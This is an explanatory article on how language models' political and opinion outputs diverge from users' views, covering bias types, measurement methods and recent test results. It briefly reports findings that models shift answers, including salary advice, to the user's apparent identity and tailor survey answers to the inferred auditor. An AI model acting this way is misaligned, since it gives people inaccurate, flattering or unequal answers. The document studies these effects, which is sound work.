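# When a generative model's output does not match the views of the people who use it

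## What does it mean for a model's output to diverge from its users' views?

A generative language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a program that produces text in response to a request. One model usually serves a very large and mixed public. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and 49% reported using AI chatbots. Users disagree about politics, religion and what counts as good prose, and a model's output can misrepresent that disagreement by leaning to one side of public opinion or by covering too little of it.

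Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot to draft a contested story about a demonstration that ended in broken windows and forty arrests. The draft is accurate and competent, but its slant differs slightly from hers. The headline uses "riot" where she would have written "protest", and the organisers do not appear until the ninth paragraph. She can fix this by explaining the angle she wants, pasting in her earlier articles or editing line by line, but all of these take up time the chatbot was supposed to save. On a breaking story, she may well leave the draft as it is.

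The journalist example comes from Castro, Gao and Martin's *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), and the choice between "protest" and "riot" comes from Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023), a plain-language account of the same research. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* measures the journalist's loss as a fidelity error, the squared distance between the text she ends up with and the one she would have written herself. Its formal model describes how users weigh this error against the time and effort of pulling the draft towards their own views. The formal model deliberately leaves out quality. It treats the draft as adequate and considers only whether it is the article she wanted.

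### Two distributions

A model writes an article about the demonstration one fragment of text (a token) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one according to those probabilities. Together, these steps give a probability to every article the model could produce, which is the model's distribution for that request. If a thousand people sent the same request, some would get drafts with "riot" and others drafts with "protest", in proportions that reflect this distribution. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the distribution directly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put American survey questions to nine models and recorded the probability on each answer letter. The paper uses a model's "opinions" as shorthand and does not assume that it has any.

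A population's preference distribution is how its views or tastes are spread over the possible answers or texts. Real preferences differ in many respects at once, but Castro and colleagues reduce them to a single number, such as the political leaning of a news article, and the illustrations below do the same.

Training shapes the model's distribution in two broad stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, which moves its probabilities towards the habits of the people who wrote that text. The second stage is training on human feedback. In its classic form, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons and use its scores to train the generative model. A reward model can have its own slant. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) converts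 the scores it gives to the possible answers to a question into an opinion distribution, which can then be compared with that of human respondents.

The default output is what the finished model produces when the user says nothing about her preferences. Steering is anything she does to move the output towards her view, through instructions, examples, a stated identity or edits. Santurkar and colleagues tested both, first giving the model only the survey question, then adding a line that presented the respondent as, for example, a Democrat.

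### Directional bias and narrowing bias

Suppose 100 journalists will cover the demonstration, and each one's preferred article falls on a scale from −3 (most sympathetic to the marchers) to +3 (most sympathetic to the police). The table compares their preferences with 100 drafts from each of three models. All the figures are invented. Variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean.

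| | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' preferences | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 15 | 70 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Model A has a directional bias. Its drafts are as varied as the journalists' views, but their centre is one point closer to the police side. Model B has a narrowing bias. Its average matches the journalists' average, but the 20 journalists at −2 and +2 will never receive a draft like the one they would have written. Model C has both biases. Castro and colleagues treat both distributions as bell curves. In their notation, directional bias means that the model's mean μ_A differs from the population's mean μ_p. Narrowing bias, which they call censoring bias, means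 that the model's standard deviation σ_A is smaller than the population's σ_p.

Comparing only averages would not reveal that model B's output diverges from its users' views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing whole distributions instead, because groups of people and models both give a range of answers.

A model's answers can narrow almost entirely to one option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed OpenAI's older GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and sent the request 200 times. It answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it always answered B, so it was responding to the instruction but still not mixing its answers. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model,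 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option when answering real survey questions.

The 70/30 case also shows that the table's categories can overlap. If 70 people in 100 favour a measure and a model favours it every time, support in the outputs is 100%, so losing the minority view has also moved the average. When opinion is lopsided, collapse onto the most common answer therefore also biases the outputs towards the majority. This doesn't happen with the 100 journalists only because their preferences are symmetrical around the middle, like a bell curve.

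### Homogenization

GPT-4o could describe the mixture it failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked for the percentages in a single reply, it gave 70 and 30. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) draws the same distinction between a model's behaviour distribution, which governs what it outputs, and its knowledge distribution, the percentages it gives when asked. This distinction affects what "unbiased" means. Castro and colleagues locate both biases in the model's prior, its learned picture of how preferences are spread, but a model with a perfect prior can still give everyone the same draft, and for a defensible reason.

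Suppose a model has the exact distribution in the first row of the table, and a journalist asks it for a draft without revealing anything about herself. The average squared distance between the draft she gets and the one she wants is 2.4, twice the variance, if the model draws at random from that distribution, and 1.2 if it always returns the middle draft. A developer who wants each user to get something close to what that user prefers, but has no information about the user, should choose the middle draft.

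The 80 journalists within one point of the middle accept the draft, because the difference is not worth an hour's editing. The 20 at the edges edit it, but stop one point short of what they would have written alone. The published articles are then 80 at 0, ten at −1 and ten at +1, with a variance of 0.2, compared with 1.2 for the preferences. The average has not moved, and the model represented the population accurately. This effect is called homogenization, which means that the texts people produce with a model vary less than the texts they would have produced without it. Castro and colleagues prove more generally that the variance of the texts falls below that of the preferences whenever everyone uses the model, even an unbiased one. They expect that random draws from the model would weaken the effect without removing it.

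Controlled experiments have found that writing with a model can make people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several of these experiments. In one, argumentative essays became less diverse across authors when people wrote them with a model. In another, access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but also more similar to each other. Comparing writers with and without a model measures homogenization directly, but it doesn't by itself show how much of the effect comes from the model's narrow range of outputs and how much from writers accepting typical ones.

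Arguments about biased AI often fail to distinguish between the model's distribution over drafts, the text that one user ends up with, and the sum of what all users publish. One of these can match users' views while another does not. Suppose the model that draws drafts at random serves all 100 journalists and nobody edits. Its distribution matches the journalists' preferences exactly, and the published articles taken together will roughly match them too, but only about 26 of the journalists will have an article at their own position on the scale. Conversely, model A would not distort any published text if every journalist fully corrected her draft. A shift that hardly matters in one article can also matter a good deal in the sum. If most of a country's newspapers replace "protest" with "riot", for example, they change how the public hears about demonstrations.

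### The reference population

All of these figures depend on which 100 journalists were chosen. With a different hundred, model A might be the one with the correct centre. Sorensen and colleagues define a model as distributionally pluralistic "with respect to a reference population" if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. Santurkar and colleagues likewise treat alignment as dependent on whom it is measured against, and they point out that no model can match Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. A claim that a model "leans left" is therefore incomplete without a reference population.

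The three populations that come up most often are the adults of a country, the users of the product, and the members of a profession. In the United States, the first two are similar in party but differ greatly in age. Pew Research Center found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots (counting people who lean towards each party), but 66% of adults under 30 and only 23% of those aged 65 or over. Use also varies by income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Comparing a model's output with the views of users instead of all adults would therefore barely change the party balance, but it could noticeably shift the typical view on questions that divide the generations. Santurkar and colleagues found that every model they tested represented people over 65 poorly. This accounts for more of the gap between a model and a country's adults than of the gap between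 a model and its users, because older people make up a smaller share of users.

In a 2022 survey of 1,600 US journalists by researchers at Syracuse University's Newhouse School, slightly more than 36% identified as Democrats, 3.4% as Republicans and 52% as independents. Party identification is a crude guide to how someone would write up a demonstration, especially when half the sample claimed neither party. Still, a model's draft at the centre of American adult opinion could plausibly be to the right of the typical newsroom. It would then be correct to call the draft right-leaning relative to journalists and balanced relative to American adults. Measurement can't settle which of these populations a model ought to match, because that is a question about values.

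A claim that a model's answers are too narrow also needs a comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If the models were fully distinct, those answers would all have come from one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the original work judged similarity against answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do, whoever wrote them. Under a stricter comparison, much of the effect disappeared, but some remained. To establish a narrowing bias in the sense used here, one would have to know how much the reference population's own answers to the same request would vary.

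### Factual error and unequal treatment

If the draft reports sixty arrests when there were forty, it contains a mistake, whatever journalists' opinions are. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if substantial parts of the population hold it. A gap in viewpoint concerns reasonable answers. Where there is a correct answer, matching a population that is wrong would be a fault. The distinction is not always clear, because an article can favour one side through its choice of facts while every sentence in it is true, as with the organisers in the draft's ninth paragraph.

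Unequal treatment of demographic groups is a separate issue, because it concerns differences between the answers that users get. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested whether answers to the same questions shift with the user's apparent identity, and found that they do, in salary advice among other areas. A model could treat journalists equally by giving them all the same draft, even if that draft were well to one side of most of their views. It could also treat users unequally while its answers, pooled over all users, matched the population's views exactly. Some differences between users' answers are not faults. A journalist who asks for a more sympathetic account of the marchers and gets one has steered the model, but a worker who gets a lower salary figure because of how she phrases her question did not ask for a lower figure.

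## How is the gap measured?

To measure the gap exactly, researchers would need to compare the model's drafts with the articles that all 100 journalists would have written on their own. Such data hardly ever exist, so researchers instead compare a model's answers with opinion polls, classify the stance of texts it writes, ask readers to rate its slant, or calculate how far its positions are from those of political parties. These methods can give different results for the same model.

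### Opinion polls

The usual way of comparing a model with a poll comes from Santurkar and colleagues. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. For each question, it records the answers of the whole US sample and of each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or widowed people.

The researchers take the model's probabilities on the answer letters, leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. In one example, they ask OpenAI's text-davinci-003 how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, with a prompt that presents the respondent as a Democrat. The model put about 55% on "a great deal", 45% on "a fair amount" and almost nothing on the other two options.

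To compare this with the human answers, they use the Wasserstein distance, W. Picture each distribution as a row of piles of earth, one pile per answer option. W is the least work that turns one row into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the number of options it travels. With N options, W can be at most N − 1, which happens when all the humans are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. The score for a question is

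score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the model's alignment with a group is the average score over all questions. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answer options into account, unlike some simpler measures. Total variation, for instance, measures how much probability has to move but not how far. If every person answered "a great deal", total variation would give the same result for a model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all". In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) describe the Wasserstein score as the field's standard metric and use the same distance.

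The score has a weakness, which an invented question with four options shows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.05 | |
| Narrow model | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Leaning model | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.97 |

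To match the narrow model's answers, 20% of the human answers have to move from option 1 to option 2, and another 20% from option 4 to option 3, so W = 0.4 and the score is 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87. For the leaning model, 10% have to move three places, from option 4 to option 1, so W = 0.3 and the score is 0.90.

The narrow model has no directional bias, but it never gives the answers that 40% of people chose. The leaning model gives every answer, but its average is 0.3 points too low. Their scores are nearly the same (0.87 and 0.90), so readers can't tell from the score which problem a model has. They also can't tell which way a model leans, since one answering 10/30/30/30 would also score 0.90. Reporting the averages and variances next to the score would solve this. The comparison also depends on the choice of distance. The narrow model is four times as far from the public as the leaning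 one by total variation (0.4 against 0.1), but only a third further by W.

A score also means little without a human comparison, so Santurkar and colleagues calculated the same score between pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and compared each model's distance from the public with the distances between those groups.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

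Measuring the gap depends on knowing the model's distribution of answers. Researchers can read its token probabilities, as in OpinionQA, or send the same question many times and count the answers. They can also ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

Each answer is a draw from the token probabilities, but how closely a count of answers matches them depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the probabilities. Czolgowski and Iyasele used 0.7, a common choice in survey simulations, which turns a 70/30 split into roughly 77/23. At 0, the model gives its most likely answer every time. A researcher who sets the temperature below 1 can therefore cause some of the narrowing she measures.

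The percentages a model states can differ widely from its token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave models the exact probability that a biased coin lands heads and told them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the correct values. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a single reply or stated the percentages.

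The way researchers read a model's distribution also changed the result for real opinions. Meister and colleagues told models which group to simulate and compared the results with that group's answers, using total variation, where lower is better. GPT-4's average error was 0.55 when they read its token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 answers and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Spreading the answers evenly over all options, which requires no knowledge of the group, gave an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 did much worse than this baseline with the first method and clearly better with the other two. Some of the error in the 30 answers is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the group's true distribution would be off by about 0.12.

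The disagreement arises partly because the requests are different. "Which option?" asks for a single answer, so a model can put nearly all its probability on the most common one, while "What percentages?" asks for a fact about the public. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's token probabilities after the fact, its error fell from 0.55 to 0.27, which suggests that its probabilities were mainly too concentrated. Flattening reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.50 to 0.47, so concentration can't be the whole explanation.

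The disagreement persists in later models. *Speak vs. Know* compares token probabilities with stated percentages on questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Averaged over three open models simulating particular groups, the two had different top answers on 37% of questions. The human answers had an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.77. The stated percentages were somewhat too spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

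Some researchers prefer stated percentages because they fit human data best, as in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). They suit someone who wants to predict a poll. They are the wrong measure for the journalist, because she gets a draft, and a model can report a split correctly without reproducing it, as GPT-4o did in the 70/30 test.

Models also contain information about opinion that their answers don't show. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) tested this in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* by probing, which means predicting the human answers from a model's internal activity instead of its output. Across 22 demographic groups, probing improved the match with human answers by 52 to 66%. The information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the last step, which converts internal activity into token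 probabilities.

A probe usually learns from human answers, so some of the improvement could come from the probe rather than the model. But Jahanparast and colleagues also changed the internal features that encode particular groups, and the model's answers moved closer to those groups or further away. This is good evidence that the information is in the model and can affect its output. They compared probing with token probabilities, so their results do not show how much it would improve on stated percentages.

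### The objection to survey answers

In the table above, an even split gets the highest score, 0.97, although it requires no knowledge of the public. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) raise a serious objection to poll comparisons on this basis in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of facts such as income and health insurance.

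The models tested favoured particular answer letters, especially A. In one illustration, a model has to answer whether a person gave birth in the past year, and it puts about 80% on A whether A means yes or no. The standard remedy is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the results, which here gives roughly 50/50. After this correction, models without instruction training gave answers close to an even split on every question. Instruction-trained models varied more, but all were still closer to an even split than to the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

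A model that answers almost at random will seem to match whichever group is most evenly divided. It scores 0.97 against the 20/30/30/20 public, but only 0.65 against a group that answers 70/20/5/5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's own polls. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without feedback training were closest to people who were lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers are the most evenly split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom every model represented poorly, are the least evenly split. The poor match with older people may therefore reflect how much they agree with each other rather than how the model treats them.

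Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options. That check rules out some order effects, but it can't rule out this one, because evenly divided groups keep their advantage however the options are arranged.

The objection weakens claims about whose opinions a model reflects, but it supports the broader claim that model answers don't resemble the public's, since no model in the study reproduced the census. Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions to the pattern in the OpinionQA polls. They matched some groups better than others in ways that an even split couldn't explain, but these differences disappeared after the correction for order.

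The models in that study are now old, and current ones may depend less on letters, but the score is still calculated the same way. *Speak vs. Know* ranks 66 countries and regions by how well their answers match the stated percentages of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia ranks second because its people's answers are split almost evenly among the options. A claim that a model matches one group better than another should therefore include the score that an even split would get for each group.

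### The stance of written texts

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from messages people send to chatbots, rather than from multiple-choice questions, which people rarely send when they use a chatbot to write. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations. Filters for language and subject left 408,100, and a GPT-4 classifier picked out 32,100 about political issues. The researchers grouped these by topic and removed spam and other unsuitable groups, which left 212 issues.

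About 8,700 of the political messages were requests for writing. Four annotators replaced the specific issue in each with a blank and removed any words that implied a side, but kept the typing errors. This gave 3,916 different templates, such as "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Each issue comes in a neutral, positive and negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Multiplying 212 issues by 3 versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. For their own tests, Röttger and colleagues used a subset with 1,000 templates and collected five responses to each prompt.

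Another model then sorts each response into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, or refusal. On 500 responses that people had also labelled, it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. The model being tested has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral prompts fall into the same category. The positive and negative prompts test whether it writes what the user asked for.

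IssueBench uses thousands of templates, so its results depend much less on any one wording, and it measures the kind of text a user would receive. But it doesn't include a population's preferences, so finding a directional bias also requires outside opinion data.

A model's stance in writing can differ from its questionnaire answers for several reasons. A questionnaire usually forces a choice, while an essay can present both sides. Questions that ask for agreement can also produce a general tendency to agree, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives as a reason for testing open text as well. Stance also depends on the type of text, since a campaign speech has to take a side, unlike an encyclopedia entry. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes that a model's closed answers can differ strongly from its open ones. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their multiple-choice results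 would carry over to ordinary use. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that even within questionnaires, the answers partly depend on who seems to be asking.

The wording of a test prompt can itself make a model's responses lean to one side. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared template prompts with freely worded ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. Human judges found the freely worded prompts about as realistic as real messages, and the templates less so. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's responses to neutral templates were 0.48 from the middle on average, compared with 0.07 for the freely worded prompts. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was largest on climate change and the war in Ukraine. For neutral writing requests about climate change, responses leaned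 towards urgent action by 1.56 with the templates and 0.06 with the freely worded prompts.

Chalkidis's explanation is that the phrases in the blanks were not neutral. For example, a request to write about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that a response is needed. IssueBench's results may not be too large by the same amount, because Chalkidis wrote new phrases for the blanks. The freely worded prompts could also have been more even-handed than real users are, and there were too few real messages to check. Still, the problem probably affects IssueBench to some degree, since one of its neutral phrases is "helping the homeless", which few people would write against.

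The problem is clearer in a Swedish adaptation of IssueBench. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 IssueBench templates before the September election. Their neutral prompts included requests for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already calls for arguments on one side. No model wrote mostly against any proposal in the neutral version, and the researchers acknowledge that their wording could be part of the reason.

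### Readers' ratings of slant

Researchers can ask people to judge the texts instead of having a model classify them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each. Stanford GSB adds that the researchers asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and included some of those questions.

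Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance which words or arguments count as left or right. They can also check whether Democrats and Republicans see the same slant in an answer. If both do, the raters' own partisanship is less likely to explain it. But readers can see a slant in a true statement, and their idea of the middle depends on their own views and their country's politics.

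Ratings of this kind also miss much of what matters to the journalist. Participants judged whether a text leaned, not whether it was what they would have written, so the results don't measure fidelity error. They can't detect narrowing either, because a model that gave every user the same balanced article would get excellent ratings even if half of them had wanted to argue for something.

### Distance from political parties

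Political parties are a convenient reference point because their positions are public and often detailed. Bruinsma and colleagues took party positions from Swedish voting advice websites, where people answer policy questions and see which party agrees with them most. The sites give each of the eight parties in parliament a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The researchers scored each of the models' texts from −2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour) and averaged the scores, leaving out refusals.

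One proposal was to introduce a third legal gender. Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position is (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74, or −0.46. The Liberals are at −1, which is 0.54 away from Grok's position. The Social Democrats and three parties to their right are at −2, which is 1.54 away, and the three parties at +2 are 2.46 away. The researchers repeated this for the 97 proposals on which every party had a position and averaged the distances.

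Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a position near zero is ambiguous because it can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out. Grok's −0.46 comes from a mixture of the two. Parties can never be at zero on this scale, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would still be one or two points from every party on every proposal. The method would still name a "closest" party, the one that most often chose the milder answers, even though the model had taken no side. The classification is also provisional because the researchers had not finished checking it against human coders.

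Röttger and colleagues compared models with party voters on the 20 issues for which they found matching data. They scored both by subtracting the share against from the share in favour, so a group that splits 80 to 20 in favour scores +0.6. Voters who score zero may be bitterly divided, while a model may score zero because it wrote only balanced texts. The voter data came from volunteers on a political quiz website, who may not be typical of their parties.

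The choice of questions can matter as much as the formula. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) measured models' agreement with Swiss parties in two ways. The first used Smartvote, a voting advice questionnaire whose four answers are worth 0, 25, 75 and 100 points. Agreement is 100 × (1 − the average squared difference / 100²), so "yes" and "rather yes" score about 94, while "yes" and "no" score 0. In the second, the models read the official summaries of 48 real referendums and voted yes or no on each. Barmettler then counted how often a model's votes matched each party's recommendations.

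On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed less with parties further to the right. This pattern disappeared on the referendums, and a model's place on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted. However, only eight models were given both tests, so a weak connection could have gone unnoticed, and some of the change comes from the referendums offering two answers instead of four.

Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendum proposals, at almost the same rate for progressive and conservative ones. A model that votes this way will agree most with whichever party recommends no most often, whatever the party stands for.

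## Which way do current models diverge, and from whom?

In American tests, most models lean towards Democrats' positions, but the size of the lean varies widely between tests. The model behind ChatGPT ranked furthest left of six in a newspaper's test in mid-2026, but ChatGPT ranked most neutral of six in a Swedish study that collected its texts a few weeks later.

### The Washington Post test

The Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, the aim was to see whether popular chatbots give balanced answers to controversial political questions. The Decoder reports the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

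| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning ones more often. Arya leaned left, although the social media platform Gab says it built the model on conservative principles. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup.

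The Post sent each question with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), a replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results. It then removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions about fringe positions.

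| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without the system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so arguing only against conquest does not show that a model leans left. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, so its answer counts as more balanced under the Post's scoring.

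The word limit better explains why answers were one-sided than which side they took. A model with room for only one argument has to pick one, and GPT-5.5 gave the left-leaning argument 24 times and the right-leaning one once. The fringe questions account for some of this imbalance, since almost everyone would choose the same side on them. But the replication found a lean in GPT-5.5's answers even without a system prompt or fringe questions.

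The paper found this by scoring which side each answer preferred as well as whether it included arguments from both, because a model could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. Of GPT-5.5's 95 answers to the remaining questions, 81.1% contained arguments from both sides, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. Claude presented both sides every time and showed such a preference in 29.5% of its answers. When answers were rated on their overall leaning, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's were left of centre, most of them moderately, compared with 15.8% of Claude's. The judges were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that made the models being scored. The author compared the two judges' scores and checked samples by hand, which makes favouritism less likely.

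### The Swedish election study

Bruinsma and colleagues collected 148,302 Swedish-language texts from six models between 30 July and 12 August 2026. Of these, 1,952 were blank, mostly from DeepSeek. The table shows how the models responded to the neutral version of the 107 proposals. The first column gives the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral, and the second gives the number on which at least half were only in favour. The other columns give the model's average distance from four of the eight parties, ordered from left to right. A lower number means the model is closer to that party.

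| Model | Neutral | Only in favour | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
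| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Each of the six models is closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but only by a small margin. The Social Democrats are practically tied with the Center Party for ChatGPT, and with the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, for Grok. Comparing eight parties in pairs takes 28 comparisons, enough that some differences will look meaningful by chance. After a standard correction for this, no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model. A model that always wrote balanced texts would also get similar distances.

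Grok differed most from the other models in the proposals it favoured. It scored +1.22, on a scale from −2 to +2, on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It also showed more support for deporting dual citizens (+1.55 against +0.68), banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36 against +0.54) and sending children to prison (+1.40 against +0.63).

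The results on gender show why the party distances are hard to interpret. The five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both a progressive proposal, a third legal gender (+0.83 on average), and a conservative one, repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). They seem to have supported whatever the prompt proposed. Grok took the conservative position on both, scoring −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal. If a model supports most proposals from both left and right, the leanings of its texts largely cancel out when researchers average its distances from the parties. The study is therefore good evidence that no model writes like a supporter of one party, but it could have missed a moderate lean.

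### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so a change of model can't explain differences between the tests in their results. DeepSeek gave purely left-leaning answers 70% of the time in the Post test, but in the Swedish test its answers were only slightly closer to the Social Democrats than to the Moderates.

One reason is that the Swedish researchers allowed about 1,000 tokens, enough for several paragraphs, while the Post allowed only 30 words. ChatGPT's results fit this explanation well. It usually writes balanced text when it has room, as it did in the Swedish study, and the replication found that GPT-5.5 presented both sides far more often without the word limit. In the journalist's case, a model might therefore write a balanced article about the demonstration but give it a slanted headline.

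The two studies also differ in their tasks and scoring. A question such as whether to keep the death penalty lets the model choose a side, while some of the Swedish prompts already favoured one. The Post recorded which sides' arguments appeared in an answer, while the Swedish study assessed the stance of the whole text. A text that mentions an objection and then dismisses it contains both sides by the Post's method but is mostly in favour by the Swedish one.

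Bruinsma and colleagues note that Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on taxation and welfare, so the same text can be left of centre in the United States and ordinary in Sweden. They suggest this helps explain why models that lean towards the Democrats do not lean clearly towards any party in Sweden. They are probably right, but the comparison is weak evidence for this explanation. The models tended to support whatever the prompt proposed, which would have hidden a lean in any country.

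### How American readers judge the models

The most direct evidence on whether ordinary people see a slant comes from an experiment by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which Americans compared pairs of answers. Polarization Research Lab reports that both Democrats and Republicans see nearly all 24 models as significantly biased towards Democratic views.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, participants'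 ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so any slant that partisans saw in those two must have been small.

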